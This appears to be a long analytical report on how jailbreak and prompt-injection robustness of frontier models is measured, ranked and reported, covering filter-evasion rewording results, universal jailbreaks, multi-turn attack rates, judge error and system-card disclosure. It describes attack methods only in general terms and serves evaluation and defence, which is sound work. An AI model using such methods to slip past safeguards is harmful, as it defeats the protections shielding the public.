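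Rewording the prompts cut the phrase filter's block rate from 20% to 5% for jailbreaks and from 25% to zero for attempts to extract the system prompt. The second drop is based on very little data, since the filter had blocked only two of eight original prompts. The study's significance tests also treat five rewordings of one prompt as independent evidence, which makes both drops look more certain than they are. The drops are still unsurprising, because the filter was built to match phrases and rewording changes them.

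Maiorano also placed a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the full set of defences and got exactly the same block rates. He concludes that the model's safety training added nothing measurable on these attacks. The scoring rule could also explain the result, because it counted an attack as blocked only if the response contained the filter's stock refusal or an error code. A refusal in Gemini's own words could have counted as a success for the attacker. Running the model without the filter and having people read its answers would better test what the safety training contributed.

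The study is most useful as a design for testing real products. A company can switch its defences on one at a time, send the same attacks at a realistic pace, and record what each defence stops. If it has more than a few defences, it also needs to test combinations, because one defence can hide the fact that another is missing.

### How quickly a result goes out of date

Fable 5 kept its name through the summer of 2026 while its safeguards changed several times:

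- **June 9.** Anthropic releases the model. Within days, according to Fortune (2026), it decides to make visible a safeguard on AI development work that had operated without users seeing it, and warns that false positives may increase.
- **July 1.** The model returns from its suspension with a new cyber classifier.
- **Week of July 13.** FAR.AI tests it and finds no universal jailbreaks.
- **August 7.** Anthropic announces the new biology classifier.
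- **September 1.** Anthropic publishes the system card for Fable 5.1, which permits users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs.

FAR.AI's biology result for Fable 5 therefore describes a classifier that Anthropic replaced less than a month later. The new classifier may be just as hard to bypass, but the July test can't show that. The September change also complicates comparisons, because it altered what the safeguards are supposed to stop. A tester who counted finding flaws in source code as a successful attack would record a sharp decline in security between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, even though the safeguards would be working as intended.

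A new version of a model can improve in one domain and get worse in others, as Grok 4.5 did. FAR.AI tested it two weeks after Grok 4.3. The number of universal jailbreaks the expert found for biology fell from ten to zero, while the other four domains stayed level or worsened. Random search found more universal jailbreaks overall against the newer model.

The fall from ten to zero probably reflects a real improvement in biology, but its size is uncertain. A modest decline in success rates could have pushed all ten attacks below the 75% threshold. Timm and colleagues had also checked their automated judges against human labels for Grok 4.3 but not for Grok 4.5, so they too relied on an old result for a new version. Grok 4.5 had a response limit of 30,000 tokens, up from 8,192, but this is unlikely to matter much because the lower limit cut off fewer than 0.1% of responses.

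### When an old result still applies

Retesting everything after each change would be expensive, so evaluators have to decide which earlier results to keep. The best basis for deciding is a specific account of what changed and a reason to think the tested behaviour doesn't depend on it. Anthropic's August announcement concerns the biology classifier, and a separate classifier handles cyber requests, so in mid-August it would have been reasonable to rely on Fable 5's July results for cyber but not for biology. This reasoning depends on the developer disclosing every relevant change, which may not happen, as with the safeguard that Fable 5's users initially could not see.

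New weights undermine the argument, because further training can affect any behaviour. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to harmful single-turn requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, yet it was the company's most robust model so far on an outside test of indirect prompt injection. No one could have predicted either result from the other. After the weights change, old results can help evaluators decide what to test first, but claims about the new version need new tests.

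Starting with known failures requires fewer tests. Repeating Grok 4.3's ten biology jailbreaks on all 72 requests would take 720 tests, while just screening the expert's 500 combinations on eight biology requests each takes 4,000. If the old attacks still work, the tester knows the system is still vulnerable. If they all fail, the developer may have blocked those attacks but not similar ones, so the tester also needs to try some new attacks.

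A small random recheck can easily miss a weakness that a full test found. Ten of the 500 combinations tested against Grok 4.3 worked. If a tester had rerun 50 of the 500, chosen at random, there would have been about a 35% chance of including none of those ten.

Customers change configurations too. If the online shop lets its assistant issue refunds without human approval, the earlier test results no longer cover the most valuable thing an attacker could make the assistant do, even if the developer has changed nothing.

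## Public comparisons of frontier models and why their results differ

A company choosing a model for its product may lack the time or skill to run its own security tests, so it may turn to one of several public rankings. The rankings are hard to combine because they cover different model versions and count different things, but a buyer who knows what each one counts can still learn from them.

### Four comparisons side by side

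Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched its Safety Index on December 1, 2026. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether models keep refusing under common adversarial techniques. One of the public evaluations is a version of *FORTRESS* (2025), a set of requests about national security and public safety. Human experts wrote its adversarial requests, paired each with a harmless one, and added four to seven questions for judging the answers to each.

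Gray Swan, a security company that runs public red-teaming contests, tests new models on requests it keeps private and publishes the results in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. The AILuminate Jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, compares how safely a model responds to the same requests with and without an attack. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes version 0.5 of the benchmark. The table also includes FAR.AI's leaderboard.

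| Comparison | Attacker | Target | Requests | Judge | Unit | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Index | Someone using common adversarial techniques, among other requests | Closed models through their developers' interfaces; open models run locally without safety classifiers | Harmful and harmless, mostly from public sets | In the original FORTRESS, language models answering written questions | One request | Weighted mean of harmful requests refused and harmless ones answered |
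| Frontier Hazard Tracker (chemical and biological misuse) | Someone using single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks | 54 models | Private | None named beside the headline figures | One attempt | Chance of a break within one attempt |
| AILuminate Jailbreak v0.5 | Someone using publicly known tactics | 39 anonymous open-weight models | 1,200 public requests, rewritten with every tactic | One language model with written instructions | One response | Share of safe responses without an attack, minus the share under attack |
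| FAR.AI leaderboard | Someone combining 67 known techniques | Four models through their developers' interfaces | 360 harmful requests in five domains | Automated judges, checked against human labels | One combination of techniques | Success on at least 75% of a domain's requests, converted into the cost of finding such an attack |

### What a weighted composite hides

Artificial Analysis has a good reason to include harmless requests. If only refusals counted, a model that refused everything would come first. The index therefore combines R, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, with C, the share of harmless requests that it answers, and gives more weight to R. The simplest score of this kind is

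score = wR + (1 − w)C,

where w is more than one half. Suppose that w is 0.7 and that two invented models get these results:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 70% | 89.6 |
| B | 89% | 91% | 89.6 |

The models tie, but A lets through 2% of harmful requests and refuses 30% of harmless ones, while B lets through 11% and refuses 9%. A government agency worried about weapons would want A. The online shop, whose customers ask about kitchen knives and drain cleaner, would probably want B. Changing the weight can also change which model comes first. A leads by 92.4 to 89.4 when w is 0.8, and B leads by 89.8 to 86.8 when w is 0.6.

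Scale AI avoids this problem on its FORTRESS leaderboard by publishing separate scores for risk and over-refusal. It ranks the models by risk and shows the over-refusal score in brackets, so buyers can weight the two scores to suit their product.

Averaging several evaluations can hide a weakness in a similar way. If five evaluations counted equally, a model that scored 95 on four of them and 45 on an adversarial one would have the same average as a model that scored 85 on all five, despite being much weaker against attacks. Cisco, which sells security products, suggests publishing attack success rates for each family of attack with every model release, which would expose such a weakness.

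Giving refusals extra weight is easiest to defend when the requests have no legitimate use. Artificial Analysis describes the harms it starts with this way. The description fits chemical weapons and child abuse well, but offensive hacking less well, because penetration testers write exploits as part of their job. Unless the hacking requests are plainly criminal, a high refusal rate may partly mean that a model is unhelpful to defenders.

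The index also tests open models without filters, while the closed models may have their developers' filters in place. Artificial Analysis says it wants to simulate what a motivated attacker could do with each model, and anyone who downloads an open model can leave out the filters. But a gap between a closed model and an open one could come from the filters, the training or both. A company planning to run an open model behind a good filter therefore can't tell from that gap how its product would compare.

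### What Gray Swan counts as an attempt

Gray Swan's reports from November 17 and 18, 2026 give these chances of a break within one attempt:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

On chemical misuse, attempts to break Gemini 4 Neon succeed about four times as often as attempts to break GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra's advantage may be smaller against a persistent attacker. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 50 attempts would produce at least one break 51% of the time against Astra and 95% of the time against Neon. If a few requests account for most of the breaks, both rates would rise much less with repeated attempts.

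Whether the results show that Astra is more resistant than Sol depends on how many attempts each figure is based on. With 1,000 attempts per model, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as the one between their chemical results about one time in seven, but it would almost never produce a gap as wide as the one between Astra and Neon.

If Gray Swan reports the raw share of attempts that its judge counted as breaks, Astra's low rate on the chemical test also means the judge can't have wrongly flagged much more than 1.4% of the model's harmless responses. The rate doesn't limit how many real breaks the judge could have missed.

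Gray Swan's contests use a different unit. In its Hazard Hunt of November 2026, each user message counted as an attempt, and participants broke a model 157,308 times in 5.7 million attempts, a rate of 2.8%. An attacker who always succeeded on the tenth message, after nine messages of preparation, would have a break rate of only 10%. The tracker's misuse tests include multi-turn attacks, so an attempt there may well be a whole conversation. The contest's lowest rate, 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra, therefore can't be compared directly with Astra's 1.4%.

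The contest's average is also a poor guide to any particular attacker's success. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, broke a model, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Many of those breaks probably reused an attack that had already worked.

Gray Swan collects attacks for its tests through contests in which participants attack models. Participants could adapt their attacks to the models in the contest, but an attack that Gray Swan later replays unchanged against a new release is static, meaning it has not been adapted to that release.

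### The resilience gap

The headline figure of AILuminate Jailbreak is the resilience gap. Testers first send a model 1,200 requests, covering 12 kinds of hazard, without any attack. A judge labels each response as violating or non-violating. The testers then rewrite each request with every attack tactic on their list, send the new versions to the same model and use the same judge. If S₀ is the share of non-violating responses without an attack and S₁ is the share under attack,

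resilience gap = S₀ − S₁.

Across the 39 models that Goel and colleagues tested, the average share of non-violating responses fell from 79.89% to 60.07% under attack, a gap of 19.82 percentage points. No model scored better under attack.

The gap shows how much worse a model gets under attack, which can be a poor guide to how it behaves there. Two invented models illustrate the problem:

| Model | Safe responses without an attack | Safe responses under attack | Resilience gap |
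|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95% | 75% | 20 points |
| Weak | 55% | 50% | 5 points |

Ranking these models by their gaps favors the weak one, although it gives attackers a harmful response twice as often as the strong one. Its gap is small because its baseline was already poor. Dividing each gap by the model's baseline still favors the weak model, which loses 9% of its safe responses while the strong one loses 21%. S₁ is the relevant figure for a buyer who wants to know how a model behaves under attack.

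The hazard categories in the real results show a similar pattern. Sexual content had the smallest gap, 6.41 points, but also the lowest share of safe responses, both without an attack (59.28%) and under attack (52.87%). Hate had the largest gap, 25.71 points, but was still among the four safest categories under attack, with 63.19% of responses safe.

A small gap can also hide many changed responses. An attack sometimes makes a response safer, perhaps because the disguised request confuses the model. If attacks turned 15% of responses from safe to unsafe and another 10% from unsafe to safe, the gap would be only five points. Goel and colleagues therefore propose measuring changes in each direction as well.

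### Grades, judges and a missing version 1.0

MLCommons converts the scores into five grades, and its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* lists the cut-offs. A model is Good if it gives a violating response between 7.7% and 23.1% of the time, Fair up to 46.3%, and Poor above that. The cut-offs are multiples of the rate for a reference model, a fairly small open model from 2025. That rate works out at about 15%, so a Good model is roughly as safe as the reference model.

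Thirty-five of the 39 models received a lower grade under attack. Grades are a coarse measure of the effect, because a model could drop a grade when its rate of violating responses rose from 23% to 24%, but keep its grade when the rate rose from 24% to 46%. A model already graded Poor could not drop any lower.

The judge is a more serious problem. Goel and colleagues tested it on a labelled set of 921 items to which they had applied all the attack techniques. It missed 17.1% of violating responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. On average, it labelled 39.9% of responses under attack as violating. Correcting that figure for the judge's errors gives

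(0.399 − 0.297) / (0.829 − 0.297) ≈ 0.19,

so the true share may have been about 19%. The same correction turns the baseline figure of 20.1% into minus 18%, which is impossible. Either the labelled set was unrepresentative, or the judge wrongly flagged safe responses less often when there was no attack. In the second case, part of the measured gap comes from the judge making more mistakes under attack, and the models became less unsafe than the gap suggests.

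Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is not accurate enough for version 1.0, but argue that it gives a stable signal and that the grading method compensates for noise. However, a judge that consistently makes more mistakes under attack will still exaggerate the gap.

The paper states other limits of version 0.5. It does not assess risk, since an attacker may need only one success. It tests English requests in single-turn exchanges, although the paper also lists translation and multi-turn set-ups among its attack methods. It weights every tactic equally, so weak tactics dilute the effect of strong ones. All but one of the tactics lowered at least one model's share of safe responses by more than 30 points, so a model's average could look acceptable while one tactic worked very well against it.

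MLCommons had planned to publish version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark, with named models, in the first quarter of 2026. In February it instead released version 0.7, which it says is not a benchmark release (MLCommons, 2026). *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) provides a taxonomy of attacks and a testing method but no scores. Maple and colleagues had not yet analysed the judge's reliability for each kind of attack, and they write that comparative results at this stage "would risk misleading interpretation".

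That was a responsible decision, given the judge's error rates. In June 2026 the MLCommons product page still listed version 0.5 as a draft. Version 0.5 appears to be the latest with scores, but buyers can't use it to choose between its models because they are anonymous.

### Following a model from one comparison to another

FAR.AI's leaderboard and Gray Swan's tracker both include OpenAI's Sol models and Google's Gemini models, but the figures below are for different versions, so they are not two measurements of the same model.

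| Developer | FAR.AI, July 2026 (universal jailbreaks found) | Gray Swan, November 2026 (chance of a break in one attempt) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: none in 1,500 combinations | GPT-6.2 Sol: 2.3% chemical, 3.3% biological |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 18 in 1,000 random combinations, 231 in 500 chosen by an expert | Gemini 4 Neon: 5.7% chemical, 6.2% biological |

The difference in counting rules could make Sol appear slightly easier to break even if both tests had used the same version. If each of FAR.AI's combinations had worked on 3% of the requests, none would have reached the 75% threshold, and FAR.AI would have counted none. A test that counted single attempts with the same attacks would have reported 3%.

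Gemini's apparent improvement is just as unreliable. FAR.AI counted 46% of the expert's combinations as successful, and Gray Swan counted about 6% of attempts as successful. The lower rate could reflect the different tests, the new model or both.

It is safer to compare the two developers within each test. FAR.AI and Gray Swan both found OpenAI's model harder to break than Google's, although they used different requests, attacks and counting rules. Their agreement despite these differences suggests that the two companies' models probably did differ in how well they resisted misuse. The size of the difference is much less certain. Gray Swan's rates for Gemini 4 Neon are about two and a half times those for GPT-6.2 Sol in chemistry and less than twice as high in biology, while FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Google's model and none for OpenAI's.

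The two tests seem to give conflicting results for biology and chemistry. Gemini 3.1 Pro had universal jailbreaks in chemistry but none in biology, whereas all three recent models in Gray Swan's table did worse on biology. The developers may all have weaker safeguards for biology, or Gray Swan's biology test may be harder. A difference that appears in every model could easily come from the test, but we can't tell from these figures which explanation is right because each domain has its own requests.

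A test that doesn't rank models can also seem to contradict one that does. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, reports that the US Government Accountability Office covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four chatbots initially refused to help, but the testers eventually obtained information they judged viable for planning attacks. This is compatible with FAR.AI finding no universal jailbreaks for a Claude model and an OpenAI model. The two groups may have tested different versions, since a product name doesn't identify a version, and obtaining one plan doesn't require a technique that works on three-quarters of requests.

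### The case for ranking models in public

Rankings exist partly because developers' own reports are even harder to compare. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argued in *HELM Safety* that the public needs standardised safety evaluations. They cited a finding that, by March 2024, evaluators had tested leading models on only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. FAR.AI makes a similar point about safeguards in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Developers usually compare a new model with its predecessor, which shows whether it has improved but not whether it is secure by a common standard or more secure than its competitors.

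A team that sends the same attacks to several models can use the same requests, number of attempts and rule for success for each. This removes many of the problems with comparing the published success rates discussed earlier. The judge may still apply that rule differently to different models, but this is easier to check when one team holds all the responses.

Public rankings can also put pressure on developers. Goel and colleagues argue that without independent measurement, the developers of the most secure systems have little incentive to keep improving, because they can't show customers the difference. FAR.AI adds that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so security across the industry depends heavily on the weakest models attackers can use. It suggests that governments could require models to meet a minimum standard before buying them. Rankings put this pressure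 on developers only if they name the models, which AILuminate Jailbreak does not yet do.

Developers' incentive to score well can also distort a ranking. A developer could raise its score on the Artificial Analysis index by training its model on the public evaluations or, if the weight on refusals is heavy enough, by making the model refuse more of everything. Private requests make the first tactic harder, and publishing the two rates separately would expose the second. These problems don't justify abandoning rankings, because developers who choose their own tests have at least as much opportunity to make their models look better than they are.

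### Which comparisons a buyer can rely on

The soundest comparisons stay within one ranking. They set two models against the same test, in similar configurations, and find a gap too wide to be noise. FAR.AI's comparison of its two strongest models with its two weakest, discussed earlier, is of this kind. Two other rankings support similar claims:

- In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra resisted Gray Swan's chemical jailbreaks better than Gemini 4 Neon did, provided that the judge treated both models alike.
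- If one open model in the Artificial Analysis index refuses clearly more harmful requests than another, its training probably makes it better at refusing requests of that kind, because the company runs both without safety classifiers.

A developer can also use the AILuminate method to compare two versions of its own model. The developer should compare how often each version responds safely under attack and have people check the judge's labels for both.

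The online shop could not use any of these comparisons to find out which model is least likely to put an unwanted kettle in a customer's basket. Artificial Analysis has left malicious tool calls for a later version of its index. Gray Swan has a separate benchmark for indirect prompt injection, and a model's result on it is more relevant to the shop than the model's resistance to requests about chemical weapons.

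## Reporting: what a reader needs to be told

A buyer who needs more than a ranking can read what developers publish about their own models. Most leading developers release a system card (also called a model card or model report) with each major model, describing the model, its safeguards and its test results. The programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's working group on biological evaluations (NTI, 2026) sets out what a reader needs to interpret such results. Each result describes one system under one procedure. The system includes the model, its system prompts, settings, tools and safeguards. The procedure includes the tasks, the evaluators' access and resources, the scoring and the baseline for comparison. Changing any of these can change the result.

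### STREAM and tests of safeguards

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of advice into a checklist, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, with 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model has dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. Twenty-three experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies commented on it. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a full point for meeting the stricter version. Only information in the report itself counts.

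McCaslin and colleagues warn that STREAM is not sufficient for red teaming. Refusals hide what the model could do in a capability test, but they are what testers want to measure in a test of safeguards. Many of its criteria are still useful for both kinds of test.

| What STREAM requires | What it tells a reader about a safeguard test |
|---|---|
| The type of attacker and the route to misuse | Which attackers the result applies to |
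| The model version, and whether it is the one released | Whether the result applies to the product |
| The safeguards active in each test | Whether the model or a filter stopped the attacks |
| Attempts to bypass safeguards, and how rigorous they were | How much effort stood behind the attacks |
| Whether testers checked an automated judge, and how well it agreed | How far to trust the success rate |
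| Confidence intervals and the number of runs | Whether a difference could be noise |
| Score thresholds, and whether testers set them in advance | Whether the developer decided afterwards what counted as a pass |

STREAM's sample text for the fourth item describes the testing of a fictional model. The testers used 47 jailbreak techniques that a red team had developed over six weeks and 240 person-hours. They spent another 12 person-hours on one test because the model refused so often. Two sentences with these details let a reader judge whether the testers worked harder than the attackers they were imitating.

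A low score on an easy biology test can rule out expert-level knowledge in a model, but an easy test of its safeguards is conclusive only if they fail.

For judges, STREAM accepts a single measure of agreement, such as a correlation, which could hide the kind of judge bias that separated systems A and B earlier. A safeguard report needs to give both of the judge's error rates for each system. STREAM also has no item for harmless requests that the safeguards block, or for how many attempts each harmful request received. Its criteria on threat models do not require a list of the attack classes that the testers left out.

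McCaslin and colleagues say that a high STREAM score is not evidence of a good evaluation. A developer that never checked its automated judge can get full credit for the item on such checks by briefly explaining why it didn't. This is reasonable for a standard that covers only reporting, since anyone who reads the explanation can discount the result, but a buyer who sees only the total score would not know to do so.

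### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* deals with safeguards directly. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, recommends that developers:

1. report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, by category of biological risk, with false-positive rates on harmless prompts;
2. report in a standard way how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs once they have;
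3. assess the safeguards for each major deployment configuration instead of once per model;
4. specify how safeguards will become stronger as a model gives more help with biology, even within one capability tier;
5. report how they reassess and update safeguards after new findings;
6. offer trusted access to vetted researchers;
7. add other forms of oversight where they relax restrictions for those researchers.

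The first recommendation would have let readers see whether Fable 5's retrained biology classifier had improved or just become more lenient. With shared benchmarks, testers also use the same requests, although the earlier cautions about training on public requests and uneven judging still apply.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes a single model with two sets of safeguards. The third recommendation matters most for products like these, because one score for "the model" would describe at most one of them.

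The fifth recommendation deals with results that go out of date. A developer that learns of a new universal jailbreak would have to explain whether its earlier conclusion still holds.

GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations focus on model-level safeguards and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches a way to combine results from all these layers into a separate "safeguard level" for each kind of attacker. These levels would be more informative than one overall grade, but readers would still need the component results to see which layer was weak.

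### Results before and after safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by FAR.AI, argues that developers should test a model before and after adding safeguards. The first test shows how much harm the model could do if its safeguards failed, and the second shows whether the safeguards work.

Its case study uses old models but illustrates the point well. The researchers measured the models' chemistry knowledge with questions mild enough not to trigger refusals, then turned the questions into dangerous requests and recorded how often the models complied.

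| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had similar compliance results, but an attacker who got past the safeguards would have gained more from o1, so its owner had more reason to protect its weights and keep testing its refusals. The researchers had no access to the models without safeguards, so they used the mild questions as a substitute.

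Even with that access, the "before" result may understate what a model can do. McCaslin and colleagues note that the version of o1 with safeguards scored higher than the version without them on two chemical and biological tests. Training a model to stop refusing can apparently make it less capable. GovAI's second recommendation adds a useful third measurement, the model's performance after an attacker has bypassed the safeguards. This is the closest of the three to what a real attacker would get.

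Outside testers also want both kinds of access. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risk, tests versions as close as possible to the one the developer will deploy and requests versions without safety filters or safety training. It follows AEF-1, a standard that it and other evaluators helped write.

A report needs to define "before safeguards", because a developer could mean either a model with no safety training or one trained to refuse but without filters. A reader who confuses the two could mistake the model's refusals for a lack of ability.

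### Cisco's breakdown by strategy

Cisco's proposal, mentioned earlier, calls for a separate attack success rate for each family of multi-turn strategies, such as role-play or gradual escalation. Cisco sells security products, so it gains if buyers conclude that a model's built-in defences are not enough. Its researchers based the proposal on 2026 tests of 15 closed models, using 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks in longer conversations.

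| Model | Success rate, single-turn | Success rate, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The results are good evidence that a single-turn rate can't be used in place of a multi-turn one. The size of the gap is harder to interpret. On the same requests, an attacker with several turns should do at least as well as one with a single turn, because the attacker can always stop after the first. The attack success rate for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was lower in the multi-turn test, which suggests that the two tests differed in more than the number of turns. Cisco's method of counting may partly explain the drop. It counts individual attacks, and there were about 4.8 per conversation, so a conversation with one success after several failures produces a low rate.

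Cisco's main argument for breaking results down by strategy is weaker. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart. But the models' overall multi-turn rates were also 80 points apart, so the gaps within strategies would be about as wide even if strategy made no difference. A model that resisted most strategies but failed badly against one would be better evidence. Cisco reports something closer to this, that even the more resistant models varied materially between strategies.

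Breaking a rate down also bases each figure on less data. Cisco ran about 466 multi-turn attacks per model, or at most 93 per strategy on average. For a model with a true rate of 13%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points overall and 7 for one strategy. The real margin is probably wider, because attacks in the same conversation are not independent.

The same problem affects Cisco's proposal to hold a release for review if the success rate of any of the most effective single-turn techniques rises by more than 3 points. Cisco chose that threshold to exceed the largest margin of error for a model's whole single-turn rate, 2.11 points. But the margin for a difference between two such rates is about 3 points (2.11 × √2). It is larger for a single technique, which has only a fraction of the prompts, so many releases would be held up by chance.

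Publishing the breakdown is still worthwhile if the number of attacks appears beside each rate. The report's results are also a good reason to disclose settings. Turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast coincided with a fall in its multi-turn rate from 88.30% to 43.47%, and a customer choosing between the modes for speed or price might not expect that difference. But the report does not meet STREAM's standard on judges, because Cisco left the reliability of its success labels out of scope.

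### Two system cards from September 2026

Anthropic published its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later. Both companies have since released newer models, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's next card. The two September cards are still close enough in date to show how two leading developers report security.

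The table compares OpenAI's section on jailbreaks with the executive summary and introduction of Anthropic's card, which is over 200 pages long and has separate sections on robustness testing. "Not given" means only that the information is not in the passages compared.

| Matter | OpenAI, section on jailbreaks | Anthropic, summary and introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | Fixed prompts written by attacker models; adaptive attacks over several turns | Harmful requests in one or several turns; malicious use of agents; prompt injection |
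| Exclusions | Production safeguards, such as classifiers; untested attack classes not given | Searching source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5.1 permits; untested attack classes not given |
| Attacker effort | Results for different numbers of attempts; hours and cost not given | Not given |
| Judge error | Not given | Not given |
| Configuration | The model without its production safeguards | Two configurations, with a promise to state which one each section evaluates |

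OpenAI reports the effect of repeated attempts well. In its adaptive tests, Astra succeeds at a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, and OpenAI plots how this success rate changes with n. Readers can look up the result for a persistent attacker as well as a casual one. For the fixed tests, OpenAI reports 95% confidence intervals. Half of the prompts in those tests come from an attacker model that OpenAI did not use to generate training data, which is a sensible check on whether Astra had only learned to resist familiar attacks.

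The comparison with earlier models is less informative. OpenAI's attacker models wrote the fixed prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so those GPT models were bound to do badly, as OpenAI acknowledges. In a separate post, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If OpenAI chose those attacks in the same way, some of the gap comes from the choice of attacks. A fairer comparison would include attacks developed against Astra with equal effort.

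These jailbreak tests leave out classifiers and other production safeguards, so they probably understate how hard the product is to jailbreak. They are useful for judging one layer of defense, but a buyer also needs a result for the whole system.

For prompt injection, OpenAI separates attacks by the user from attacks hidden in outside content. The average share of hidden attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the share that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a roughly eighteenfold reduction. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, 100 attempts would still have a 19% chance of at least one success. OpenAI also retired two older prompt injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them, which is reasonable but makes it harder to compare cards over the long term.

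Anthropic names two configurations and promises to state which one it tested, but its descriptions of them are confusing. In the summary, it describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards", while in the introduction it describes the model as having none. It also mentions a third, "helpful-only" version without any safeguards in the introduction. To judge what the model could do with every protection removed, a reader needs to know which version produced each result.

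The summary also states that Anthropic has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1". Critical is the top level of the company's draft severity scale, so the statement does not rule out that jailbreaks were found one level below. The summary would be more informative if it gave the number found at each level and the hours testers spent looking.

Judge error is the easiest of these omissions to fix. In an earlier card, a version of GPT-5.2 did worse than its predecessor on one jailbreak test. OpenAI examined the errors and attributed some to the grader and the rest to an apparent decline in the model's behaviour. It did not say how many errors were of each kind, so readers cannot tell how much of the worse result was due to the model.

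OpenAI keeps a dated change log, a good practice that other developers could copy. Within three weeks of publication, the company had clarified the limits of its alignment tests and corrected health scores that a misconfiguration had distorted. A reader who had cited the old scores could see that they had changed and why.

### What the law and official guidance require

Companies publish much of this voluntarily, but some legal duties now apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes two laws that rely on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB-53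 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and they can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework.

A framework describes how a company will manage risk, not how its product performed against attacks. A developer can also supply a framework to a regulator without showing it to buyers. The online shop could therefore choose a model from a fully compliant developer and still not know how well the model's safeguards had withstood prompt injection.

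The legal force of a framework also depends on how much the company promised. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices in the group would have scored 54%. Many frameworks contain phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to show that a company has broken a commitment. Fining companies for violating their own frameworks could discourage them from making precise commitments.

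These scores measure written commitments, so a company could do better or worse in practice. They are also from 2025, and companies may have revised their frameworks since.

In the United States, the main federal guidance comes from NIST, whose AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. According to Cisco, the framework and its companion profile for generative AI call for adversarial testing but don't specify whether attacks should take one turn or several, or how to break down the results. Cisco makes the same criticism of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which will require tests of robustness and cybersecurity from December 2027. Cisco's own proposal would fill this gap. If Cisco is right about the rules, a developer could meet the testing requirement by running only single-turn jailbreak tests and reporting a single average.

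### Attacks that outsiders cannot check

Testers who report more fully must decide how much to reveal about attacks that work. If they publish a jailbreak, criminals can copy it. The developer can also patch that exact text, so the attack is no longer a useful test. But if they keep it private, outsiders can't check whether it worked, whether the requests were harmful or whether the judge was right. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that many requests in one study broke no rule, which was possible only because the study's researchers had published the requests.

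Testers have several ways to give readers some evidence without releasing a usable attack:

- **Aggregate results.** Testers publish success rates by attack class but no prompts. Readers can compare classes but can't recount the successes.
- **Redacted examples.** STREAM asks for at least one sample question and answer and lets developers black out the dangerous parts. Readers can judge how difficult the test was, though not whether the answer was correct.
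- **Attestation.** The developer gives the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, which makes a statement for the public report. STREAM gives full credit for this. Readers have to trust the independent body, so they need to know what it saw and what it checked.
- **Private disclosure.** A researcher reports the attack to the developer, waits for a repair and then publishes some account of it. The public learns of the weakness late, but attackers get less use out of it.

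Of these, attestation best supports a claim that safeguards held, because someone outside the company can examine the failed attacks and judge whether the testers tried hard enough. Private disclosure suits cases where an outsider has found an attack that works.

Disputes are hard to settle without a neutral assessor. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. An independent expert with access to the full conversation and a public definition of success could have given readers an assessment in addition to the two competing statements.

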